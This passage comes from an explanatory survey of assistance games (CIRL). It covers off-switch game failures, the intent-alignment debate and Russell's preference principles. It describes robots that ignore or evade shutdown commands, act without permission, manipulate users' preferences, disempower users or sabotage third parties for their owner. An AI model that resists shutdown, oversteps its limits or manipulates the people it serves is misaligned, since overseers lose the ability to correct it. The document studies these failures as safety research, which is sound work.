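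Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about θ and calculates that shutting down is not the best choice for any value of θ. The theorems about deference do not apply because they assume the robot's posterior belief about θ is correct, and more evidence never corrects this robot's error.

Carey then tried a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path. She receives 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the point where she could give the command, it does, and she loses again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is no better. A large reward makes working robots shut down too, and a reward that exactly compensates the robot for what it gives up fails if avoiding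 the button brings even a trivial gain.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. Suppose the robot's code confuses a good action with a bad one and always carries out the bad one. The human repeatedly orders the good action, and the robot records that it predicted her orders perfectly and ends the trial. If the good action was "shut down", she can no longer switch the robot off.

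Carey prefers to fix this with a small module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but did not construct one.

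*The Off-Switch Game* had already named model misspecification as a subject for future work. Rohin Shah, reviewing the debate in his newsletter on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, agreed that a robot with wrong beliefs about the reward would quite likely ignore shutdown commands. He thought this objection was serious mainly if designers can't even write down a reasonable prior over reward functions, which he called quite a strong claim. He took the same view of fully updated deference, the problem that a robot that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has nothing more to learn.

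Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they aren't evidence of how common such bugs are. But the example shows that an off switch that depends on the robot's beliefs can fail when those beliefs are wrong.

### Repeated play and the price of a question

A robot with correct beliefs can also refuse to switch off if the off-switch game changes slightly. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) varied three of the game's assumptions to test whether the robot stayed corrigible, meaning disposed to let its operators correct, redirect or shut it down.

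They first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one of them and the human tells it to switch off. It now knows that this action is bad, but knows nothing about the other one and has 99 rounds left. Switching off is worth 0, while staying on might be worth more, so the robot takes no action that round and then proposes the other action. Shah had similarly noticed that if a robot knows that doing nothing is safe, its best plan may be to disable the switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it understands why she wanted it off.

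The original robot disobeyed partly because the human's "switch off" could mean either that she rejected its current plan or that she rejected everything it could do. Freedman and Gleave fixed this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan without ending the game. If she still says "switch off", she is telling the robot that none of its possible actions is worth taking, so it has no reason to stay on.

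Human error also becomes more of a problem in a long game, because a plan covering many rounds is harder to judge than a single action. The more mistakes the human makes, the more reason the robot has to overrule her. The obvious remedy is to ask her only about small, simple steps. One commenter objected that small steps are not always easier to judge, since nobody could usefully approve, one at a time, the bits a machine sends over an internet connection.

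Small steps also mean many questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate, which would be safe but practically useless. If asking reduces the reward, the best robot skips some questions. In the hotel example with the confident assistant, asking Alice is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so the assistant shouldn't ask if her irritation would outweigh that gain. In the extreme case, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if sending messages reduces the reward and the robot has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

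Freedman and Gleave were not very alarmed by these robots. Most of the disobedient ones in their examples pause, gather information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and called for research on how much disobedience is safe. That seems sensible, though a handful of small constructed games is weak support for the hope that corrigibility fails gracefully. Gleave added in a comment that, as far as he knew, the researchers who proposed CIRL had never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced.

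### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The 2017 theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, drops this assumption. Each player sees only part of the situation, but the human is still perfectly rational, asking the human still carries no penalty, and the robot still has the right model.

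In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. If the code runs, both players receive:

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
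|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the code doesn't run, both receive 0. If the assistant always asks, she says no with version 1.0, where running the code gives an average payoff of −1, and yes with version 2.0, where the average is 2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1.

The assistant can do better by running old-style code without asking and asking only about new-style code. Old-style code is then worth +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, she says no with version 1.0, which avoids the crash worth −5, and yes with version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the two can achieve. So the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though its human never makes a mistake. Because the assistant asks only about new-style code, she can also tell from being asked which kind it has written.

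Garber and colleagues identified two conditions under which the assistant can always defer without loss. One is that it has no useful information that she lacks, as in the original game. The other is that it can tell her everything it has observed before anyone acts. If the assistant could say which code it had written, she would approve only the two good combinations and the average would rise to 2. (She could equally well tell the assistant her version and let it decide, which also gives 2. The mathematics is indifferent as to who has the last word.)

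Partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant asked the human less often when she had more precise information about her own computer. Letting the assistant send messages too short for a full report can have the same effect. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, but it can raise or lower deference.

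Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to object even when a robot disobeys only if doing so earns the human more, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A robot that avoids shutdown to maximize an incomplete payoff is a worry even if it plays the game perfectly.

### The kind of reasoner the proof needs

Neth's objection concerns the robot. The 2017 proof resembles I. J. Good's (1967) theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. People often give extra weight to the worst case, and designers may want machines that do the same. Such a machine can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally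 intractable in general, so a real machine will at best approximate it. A machine that takes this into account can sometimes rationally turn down free information.

Even a machine that satisfies Good's theorem may not defer. Return to the assistant that thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and suppose that her answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

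0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant does so once the error rate ε is above about 1.2 percent. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct an assistant confident enough to book without asking.

Good's theorem does not prevent this, because it covers a machine that learns by hearing Alice's answer and then chooses for itself, whereas a machine that defers commits itself to doing what she says. The assistant in the example never loses anything by listening as long as it remains free to book the hotel anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

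Here too, one could reply that a machine with good reason to think Alice has misspoken should overrule her, and Neth agrees if the machine has a sensible prior. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. Once human answers can mislead, whether the switch works depends on that prior. In Russell's example, a machine plans to stop climate change in a way that would turn the sky orange. If such a machine were confident enough in its plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers, it would not ask them.

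Benavoli and colleagues answered objections of this kind. To address the computational objection, they simulated 1,000 humans who each sent the robot 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that used rough approximations to Bayesian updating did so in some cases. Approximate updating is therefore better than ignoring uncertainty, but it does not restore the guarantee. On human error, they agree with Neth. Their theorem shows that if the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer, and whether it defers depends on the specific numbers.

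They also found that designers can remove one source of apparent human error. If a questionnaire forces someone to choose between two options she is torn between, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her as unreliable, and if it is confident in its own judgment, it will stop deferring to her. Letting her answer that she cannot rank the options removes this reason to overrule her.

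### Making the command an order

For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a robot that ranks outcomes first by whether it has complied with the human's shutdown instruction. It compares how well it has done its task only among outcomes that are equal in compliance.

A large bonus for compliance would not be enough, because it would have to exceed whatever the robot could gain by carrying on, and that gain grows with the number of tasks it has left. An infinite bonus would swamp the differences between tasks, so the robot could not choose among them. The dictionary ordering avoids both problems. It does not address all of Carey's concerns, though, because the model takes the human's instruction as given and so does not cover a robot that acts early to prevent the human from giving it. Benavoli and colleagues leave questions of timing, and of how to build such a ranking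 into a real system, to later work.

In this design, as in Carey's verified module, the robot treats "shut down" as an order. It obeys without considering what the command reveals about U, even if it is 97 percent sure of its plan. The CIRL robot has no rule that it must obey. It aims only to maximize the human's reward, and its obedience follows from that aim when the conditions of the theorem hold.

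## 2018 to 2021: assistance games read as a model of a machine that tries to help

A robot that obeys a person only when it thinks obedience serves her is in some ways like a good human assistant, who may question or ignore an order that looks like a slip of the tongue. Christiano had used a well-meaning assistant to explain his definition of alignment: an AI is aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. In 2018, Rohin Shah explained why he liked this definition but did not mention assistance games. He connected the two only in a later review, where he wrote that assistance games seem to formalize an aligned agent in a toy setting.

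### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah described two ways to divide the work of building AI systems that do what people want. The definition-optimization decomposition separates defining the behaviour people want from finding out how to produce it. Ambitious value learning is an attempt at the definition half. The motivation-competence decomposition, which Christiano's definition suggests, separates getting a machine to try to do what people want from making it competent enough to succeed.

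In the kitchen example, a designer following definition-optimization has to write down a score for every possible breakfast, including those where the coffee has run out, and then build a machine that gets the highest score. A designer following motivation-competence wants a machine that tries to make the breakfast the woman would like, and expects it to improve with practice.

Shah preferred the motivation-competence split mainly because of how each approach fails. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes hard for it, so a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad outcomes. A well-meaning but incompetent machine will usually make small mistakes, though Shah allowed for exceptions, such as one that builds an unaligned successor. He also argued that people already solve the motivation problem. He could imagine a person sincerely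 trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. His last reason was that researchers had spent years modelling AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah conceded that the motivation-competence split is informal, whereas definition-optimization can use the mathematics of expected utility. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximizer, which would bring back the old problems, but he did not find that argument compelling.

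It is unclear which side of this contrast CIRL belongs on. Formally it looks like definition-optimization, since the designer writes down a game and an algorithm searches for the pair of policies with the highest value. But the designer leaves θ open. The robot acts on the human's goal and has to learn about θ from the human. Shah considered it a weakness of definition-optimization that such interaction is awkward to include. In another discussion he put CIRL in a "weird in-between place", between a machine that optimizes a known utility function and one that maximizes no simple utility function.

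### Intent alignment as a "generalization"

In his review, Shah wrote that intent alignment seems like a "generalization" of assistance games. The robot in an assistance game has a belief about θ and a reason to improve it. A machine trying to help someone should likewise form a belief about what that person values and gather information to refine it.

The decision whether to ask a question shows how close the two are. Christiano wanted an aligned AI to weigh the stakes, its own confidence and the annoyance before asking H about the fruit, and an assistance game turns this into a small sum. Suppose the right fruit is worth *v* to H and the wrong one nothing, the robot gives its best guess a probability of *p*, and a question costs H an amount *c* in irritation. Buying on the guess is worth *pv* and asking first is worth *v* − *c*, so the robot should ask when

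(1 − p)v > c

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 1 (invented numbers), a robot that is 80 percent sure should ask, because its expected loss from guessing is 2, which is more than *c*. A robot that is 95 percent sure should not ask, because its expected loss is only 0.5. If H is allergic to one of the fruits and *v* is 100, both should ask. A robot that overestimates *c* will ask too rarely. Christiano allowed for that error too, since an aligned AI may not understand when it is all right to interrupt.

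Shah hoped that designers could get this behaviour without the assumptions CIRL needs, such as the assumption that the human has a fixed reward function and knows what it is. Elsewhere he wrote that a robot could cope with changing preferences by learning a more complicated reward function, in which Alice prefers sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020. But that function may not help the robot work out what she prefers in 2025.

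Intent alignment is also more general in a way that Shah does not mention in his comment. An optimal CIRL robot has the right aim and draws the best possible conclusions from its evidence, while Christiano's definition requires only the right aim. A robot that tries to serve θ but reasons badly about it could be aligned in his sense without being a solution to the game.

The robot in the game has the right objective by stipulation, a convenience that real designers lack. Shah later explained that this matters for deep learning because training searches for a program that performs well on the training inputs, and only some of the many programs that do so reason like the robot in an assistance game, keeping track of what they don't know about the human's wishes. The formalism describes the reasoning a designer would like the program to have, but does not provide a way to select that program.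 This was a large part of why Shah did not work on assistance games himself, although he thought them a pretty great framework.

### Apples, oranges and expected reward

CIRL can also be judged by Christiano's test of whether the machine aims at what H wants de dicto, that is, under the description "what H wants". The result is a reconstruction, since nobody designed CIRL with this test in mind.

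Suppose a robot is 80 percent sure that H likes apples, cannot ask, and earns 1 for the right fruit and 0 for the wrong one. It buys apples. If H in fact likes oranges, both players get 0, which is the feature of CIRL that seemed closer to the de re reading. But a policy's score in the game is V, which averages over all the values θ might have, rather than the result of one shopping trip. Buying apples has the highest average, 0.8. The robot's policy can depend only on what it has observed, so with the same evidence it would buy apples for an apple lover or an orange lover. A robot that brings the wrong fruit can therefore be optimal, just as Christiano's well-meaning shopper is aligned.

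A substitution test gives the same answer. When H likes oranges, "the reward H's θ assigns" and "the reward for getting oranges" refer to the same quantity. Yet the robot picks the action with the highest expected value of the first, while expecting that action to score badly on the second. Its aim is de dicto because it maximizes R(·; θ) whatever θ turns out to be.

### How wrong can a machine be and still be trying?

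Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, doubted that this test rules out much. She asked about a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning with a poor model of human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function. It could be called aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is. But then it is hard to distinguish a machine that is wrong about the user's wishes from one that is pursuing something unrelated.

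Suppose a programmer introduces a bug in the kitchen robot by swapping two numbers, so that the robot thinks people who want tea reach for the coffee grinder nine times in ten, and people who want coffee do so one time in ten. The robot starts at 50 percent for each drink. After the woman reaches for the grinder once, its belief that she wants coffee falls to 10 percent, and after three such mornings it is about 0.14 percent. The robot brings her tea with growing confidence, even though it is trying throughout to give her what she wants.

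Shah replied that the learner Kosoy described is not intent-aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy, and that it is more clearly not corrigible. He offered no rule for deciding such cases, but thought that in most of them someone with all the information about the situation would find the answer fairly clear. Kosoy objected that alignment then depends on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah accepted this but said an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

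Kosoy also described a machine very close to the CIRL robot. It maximizes "true reward", a symbol that by definition means whatever the user truly wants. One can call this machine intent-aligned and attribute any harm it does to innocent mistakes. But unless the designers build specific assumptions about true reward into the machine's prior, she wrote, it "can be anything at all." In CIRL, the prior and the human model supply those assumptions. If the model has people acting at random (β = 0), nothing the woman does will change the robot's beliefs about her reward, and it will pursue whatever its prior favoured. By its own estimate, it will still be maximizing her expected reward. So knowing that a CIRL robot passes the de dicto test is little help in predicting what it will do until its prior and human model are specified.

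Shah agreed with much of this. He thought CIRL made some progress towards a mathematical definition of safety, but shifted the problem to finding a well-specified set of hypotheses about rewards and behaviour. Intent alignment also shifts the problem, he said, to defining "trying". Kosoy preferred to specify a learning procedure and assumptions about the world, and then prove a limit on how much the user can lose if the assumptions hold. Shah pointed out that this approach would also rely heavily on the prior. She replied that a proof at least establishes whether the assumptions are sufficient, while whether they are realistic is a question for common sense and the other sciences.

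Kosoy and Shah disagreed more sharply about how bad a well-meant mistake could be. Kosoy's example was a machine that becomes convinced it is inside a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence. It takes an irreversible step that the simulated user would approve, and the real user is harmed. Shah granted that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially in a system trained to be corrigible.

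Shah defended working on the looser target with an analogy. Someone has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin gave more heads or more tails, and can build one of two machines to help. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1 percent chance of misreporting each toss. Machine B is perfect but has only a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. Shah gave no totals, but machine A leads to the right answer about 97 percent of the time, while trying for machine B, and guessing if it isn't ready, does so 75 percent of the time. He did not mean the numbers as a model of AI safety. The analogy assumes that the errors are small and independent, but the robot with the swapped numbers makes the same error every morning.

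### What "competence" has to cover

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, liked Shah's decomposition but disliked how it affected which problems seemed urgent. If alignment covers only motives, then helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs become matters of competence, and readers may conclude that these problems can wait.

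Christiano partly conceded this. He said it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities, and that he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives. Shah defended prioritizing that problem. He thought a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less optimistic about manipulation, which he expected would take great competence to defend against.

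Dai answered that it is easy to realize one should help but much harder to do it. A machine also cannot tell which actions are irreversible and high-impact without already knowing a good deal about what matters. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think all her resources should go into preventing space colonization, and would therefore see spending them on anything else as an irreversible loss.

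He also worried that well-motivated AIs could damage human values by accident. They might give people more power than their moral development can keep up with, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An ordinary CIRL game can't represent this damage, because nature draws θ once at the start and the robot can't change it. A designer who drops the fixed reward function, as Shah hoped to, would have to deal with such damage.

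Dai also objected that solutions to the two halves, motivation and competence, are hard to combine. Engineers can plug a good utility function into increasingly powerful optimizers. A perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H would solve the motivation problem, but there is no standard way to make it more competent. Engineers could give it a superintelligent question-answering system, but it might carelessly ask a question that sets off a harmful plan. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation meant well. Dai replied that the whole system would by then no longer be trying to do what H wants. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions, which makes alignment depend on the situation as well as the system.

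Shah conceded that the lack of a clean division was a weakness. CIRL has a cleaner division, because a better algorithm can solve the same game without any change to the game's prior or reward function. But it gets this division by keeping the form of a definition followed by an optimization, which Shah wanted to get away from.

### What H wants the machine to do, and what H's goals are

Dai asked Christiano how being aligned differed from being corrigible, in the exchange that led Christiano to write out his definition. Christiano replied with the example of an AI that is given an indirect definition of his long-term values and optimizes those values effectively. It would probably disempower him in the short term to expand faster and keep him safer. He called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility generally implies alignment, but not the reverse.

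If θ encodes a person's long-term values, an assistance game can reward a machine for taking control away from that person. The machine may do this while trying to help, in Christiano's sense, which is a problem for anyone who finds the intent-alignment reading of CIRL reassuring.

The example also exposes an ambiguity in "what H wants". In a later forum discussion, one participant separated what H wants the machine to do from what H's goals are. Combined with the difference between trying and succeeding, this gives four options:

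| | What H wants the machine to do | H's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine intends it** | Intent alignment, by Christiano's wording | No settled name |
| **The machine achieves it** | "Outcome alignment" to one person who replied | "Outcome alignment" as the questioner understood it |

Another participant used the example of an employee to explain the difference between the columns. An employer may want her parents to be well looked after without wanting her employee to look after them. Somebody else suggested that the right-hand column is only a special case of the left, in which H wants the machine to work out her true goals and pursue them. But not everybody wants that from a machine, and the employer doesn't want it from her employee.

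CIRL can model either column, depending on what the designer takes θ to be. It seems to belong in the right-hand column because the reward function scores states of the whole world. If the employer's θ gives weight to her parents' comfort, a robot that can reach their house has a reason to go there. However, R also takes the robot's action as an input, so her θ can include a strong dislike of robots that visit her parents uninvited, and then the robot will stay away. Hadfield-Menell's two descriptions of θ also fall in different columns, with what a person would like the system to do on the left and welfare on the right.

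### How "alignment" came to have several meanings

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Christiano recalls that Stuart Russell originally chose "alignment" because it suited the problem of aligning an AI's values with human ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted a term for the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe. According to a later account from MIRI's side, it had coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a neutral replacement for "Friendly AI", a name that made the whole subject sound like giving machines good values. Russell, and later Christiano, understood the new term differently. According to the same account, MIRI was at fault for failing to coordinate with Russell on the meaning.

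Christiano had been writing about "AI control", following Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "AI alignment" instead, in an email thread with about a dozen people, and Christiano adopted it. He understood it to mean the problem of getting an AI to act for the person it works for. Arbital, a reference site, defined AI alignment more broadly, as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Dai thought this broader meaning had come first and should keep the name. Christiano objected that it would cover almost anything, including the physics an AI would need to avoid causing a disaster with a high-energy experiment.

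Shah suggested calling the narrower problem "motivation", which Christiano rejected, partly because it made machines sound too human. Christiano then offered to call his work "de dicto value alignment", since people had traditionally used "value alignment" in the de re sense. Dai said that using this phrase consistently would remove most of his worry. Christiano and Dai also discovered that they had understood "want" differently. Dai had taken it to mean what a person currently thinks she wants, while Christiano meant an idealized version that is hard to define. To Christiano, "what H truly values" meant the same thing with more emphasis.

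As Christiano uses the term, intent alignment is a kind of value alignment, and a CIRL robot whose θ stands for a person's idealized values can be an example of both. Later writers have often used the term to mean something much closer to obedience. In the discussion *intent alignment seems incoherent*, one participant uses it for short-term personal intent, or "following instructions as they were intended", arguing that people don't have many long-term intentions. The off-switch robot that is 97 percent sure of its plan and acts without asking can still be aligned in Christiano's sense, but it is not aligned in the later sense if the woman has told it to ask first.

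## 2019 onward: what it means to make human preferences a machine's only objective

A CIRL robot's purpose is to serve a person's preferences, whether or not it asks her before acting. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposed three principles for AI designers, under which a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Rohin Shah's review of the book described CIRL as a formalization of these principles for one human and one robot.

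| Principle | Part of the game | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | Both players receive the human's reward, R | The robot scores when the woman gets the drink she wants |
| At first, the machine does not know what those preferences are | Only the human observes θ, and the robot starts from the prior P₀ | 50 percent for each drink |
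| What people do is the ultimate source of information about their preferences | The robot updates its belief after each human action | It sees whether she reaches for the grinder or the tea tin |

The game does not fully match the principles. The first principle covers all human beings, but the game has only one human. The third principle also includes a claim about what preferences are. Russell wrote that if a preference affected none of a person's choices, actual or hypothetical, it would probably be meaningless to say that it existed. The game does not include this claim, because θ determines the reward whether or not the human's behaviour ever reveals it.

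### What Russell counts as a preference

Russell asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life they might lead in enough detail to feel like living it. The life they would then choose is the one they prefer. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. This definition is as broad as the ambitious end of Christiano's spectrum, although a robot that can only make drinks has reason to learn very few of those preferences.

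The film test separates what people prefer from what they choose. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. Russell says a machine should not conclude that Lee wanted to lose, because he wanted to win but could not work out the right move. People can also be ignorant of their own preferences, whereas the human in the 2016 game always knows θ. Russell, for example, had deliberately never tried durian, which some people adore and others compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he would like it.

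Russell denies that designers should give machines values of their own. He calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake he wants to avoid, because values are very difficult to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. His machine instead learns to predict which life each person would prefer, using a separate model for each of billions of people if necessary. A robot in a vegetarian household would cook without meat, but it would cook steak for the neighbours if they borrowed it for a dinner party. Similarly, the CIRL robot learns that a person wants coffee without wanting any itself. Russell prefers the word "preferences" because "values" suggests moral judgements.

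Russell's machine pursues what people value without adopting any of their values, which can be interpreted as value alignment with a de dicto aim. Designers still have to build in the first principle, including its substantial commitment that human preferences are the machine's only objective.

### No goals of its own

A machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences places no value on its own survival. Russell accepts that it may protect itself to remain useful, or because its owner would dislike paying for repairs. But any separate preference for survival would give it a reason to act against people's wishes.

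The assistant that considers booking a hotel for Alice shows how little it takes. In the version where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, asking was worth 40.5 and booking without asking 40. Now suppose that her "no" also switches the assistant off, and that a designer adds a bonus *s* for staying on. Alice says yes nine times in ten, so

ask = 40.5 + 0.9s

book without asking = 40 + s

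The assistant stops asking once *s* is above 5, a small amount next to a booking that may be worth 90.

Making human preferences the only objective also rules out concern for animals as a separate goal. In one of Russell's examples, a domestic robot has hungry children to feed and an empty refrigerator, so it cooks the cat, having considered its nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Under the first principle, this is a mistake because the family loved the cat and other people find such things horrible. The cat's interest in staying alive does not count separately. Russell accepts this, and thinks it would be hard to justify building machines that care more about animals than people do. He expects that animals would benefit anyway from less short-sighted decisions, and that machines would adapt if people came to care more about animals. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks animals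 matter whether or not people care about them.

Instructions, too, count only as evidence about preferences. Russell imagines a woman, Harriet, who stops at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station has none. A robot that treats the order as a goal would travel two hundred miles to the nearest town and return ten days later with a dried-up cup. A better robot would infer that Harriet expected to find coffee nearby at a normal price, and would tell her that there isn't any. If she only wanted something to wake her up, a cola would do.

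### What people want and what is good for them

Russell adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, under which a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. Suppose Harriet wants to climb Everest. Her robot, Robbie, could carry her to the top, but she would object because she wants the challenge as well as the summit. He can check her training and equipment, and may then have to accept her right to run an appreciable risk of death. A machine whose objective was her safety would try to keep her at home. The same principle applies to the woman who wants a third coffee at ten at night. If she would choose the life with the coffee and a bad night's sleep after seeing films of both possible lives, the robot should make the coffee.

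Sometimes it is unclear what a person wants even when her choice is clear. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it only added discomfort. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a remembered experience mostly by its worst and last moments. A machine that tried to minimize discomfort would pick the shorter trial, unlike one that followed people's choices.

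Russell replies that people need not prefer the experience with the highest sum of momentary pleasures. Somebody may prefer the sequence 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 to five moments worth 10 each, perhaps because she will remember the 40 for years. If these numbers are the rewards in a CIRL game without discounting, the second sequence scores higher, by 50 to 40. A designer can fix this by letting the state record the best moment so far and rewarding only improvements on it, so that the first sequence scores 40 and the second 10. More generally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward function cannot easily express a preference that extends over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, unless the state contains the relevant history.

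### Preferences that change

Russell distinguishes updating a preference from changing it. Someone who tastes durian for the first time and loves it has learned what her preference was, whereas someone whose tastes change after brain surgery has learned nothing about her old tastes.

When a person's preferences really change, the machine has to choose between the earlier and the later ones. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens, and they were right to follow his earlier wishes. But people's views on medical treatment often change dramatically after they become seriously ill, and it seems wrong to hold patients to what they said when they were healthy. Under Russell's principles, machines follow people's current preferences, which suits the patient but would have led to Ulysses's death.

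A machine that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences also has a reason to change them. Suppose a woman likes a rare coffee that her robot can find on only 60 mornings out of 100. The robot could gradually accustom her to instant coffee, which never runs out. If each drink she likes at the time is worth 1, the robot scores 60 by serving her old taste and nearly 100 by replacing it. If the designer instead scores every morning by her original taste, and instant coffee is worth 0.2 on that scale, replacing her taste scores only about 20. But then the robot will also resist changes of taste that she makes on her own. Russell thinks that social media algorithms already do something similar when they make users more predictable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same incentive in an assistant whose reward depends on the user's latest request, because it gains by steering the user towards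 requests that are easier to satisfy.

Any useful household robot will affect what its owner wants, so a ban on influencing preferences would not work. Russell suggests that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. Many people would welcome changes that came from travel, debate or hard thinking, without knowing the changes in advance. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral and admits that some people will dispute the label.

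Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that meta-preferences are themselves values and can conflict in the same way, so appealing to a higher level either never ends or ends arbitrarily. This is a good objection to meta-preferences as a complete solution, but they could still rule out the clearest cases, since hardly anyone wants a machine to change their tastes just to make its task easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a harder case, in which a person's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The person may sincerely endorse both the new preference and the process that produced it.

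### Harriet, Ivan and Somalia

So far the machine has served one person. Russell first considers a loyal machine that pays attention only to its owner. Shah retells one of his cases with a Harriet who is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her AI agent arranges for Ivan to be even later. (In the book, Harriet has forgotten an anniversary dinner that clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, and Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane with a computer malfunction.)

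A robot that has learned Harriet's preferences won't do this if she cares about Ivan's time, but nothing in θ prevents it if she doesn't. Loyal machines therefore do the most for people who care least about others. Russell doubts that laws would solve the problem, because making Harriet liable for whatever Robbie does would give Robbie a reason to avoid detection, and because much antisocial behaviour is legal, such as walking past a heart attack victim so that the ice cream doesn't melt. Shah is less worried. He thinks the present practice of penalizing people who break social norms may scale up too if everyone has a powerful AI system. He expects the result to depend on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to catch those who do.

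The alternative is a machine that serves everybody. Harsanyi proved that if an agent maximizes expected utility, and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone else is, it must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

He argued separately that the weights should be equal, and Russell starts from equal treatment. If delaying Ivan raises Harriet's utility by 2 and lowers Ivan's by 5, the sum falls by 3, so Robbie leaves Ivan alone.

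The theorem assumes that people have the same beliefs about the world. If they don't, a machine acting for all of them has to give more weight over time to the preferences of those whose predictions come true. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90 percent, Bob thinks it is 10 percent, and their preferences start with equal weight. After it rains, Alice's preferences count nine times as much as Bob's. Both would have accepted this arrangement beforehand, because each expected to be right.

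Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale. When a robot serves only one person, multiplying that person's reward function by 1,000 doesn't change the robot's plans, but in a sum it gives that person 1,000 times as much weight. A machine can't infer the scale from choices alone, because someone who values a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1 behaves the same way as someone who values them at 1,000 and −1,000. Russell suspects that people's scales don't usually differ by very large factors, and that neuroscience could help machines compare them.

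He also considers people who care about each other. Let *a* and *b* be the well-being of Alice and Bob. Alice cares only about herself, while Bob cares half as much about Alice as about himself:

U(Alice) = a

U(Bob) = b + 0.5a

The total is 1.5a + b, so the machine favours Alice because Bob is kind. If it has ten units to share, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share, it gives Alice six and Bob four. Bob's utility would rise from 2.28 to 2.41 if they had five each, so Russell is wrong in this example to suggest that Bob would be at peace with such a result and would resist a transfer from Alice. Whenever the machine has found the best split, a small transfer from Alice would raise Bob's utility, because the total would barely change and Bob would gain about what Alice lost.

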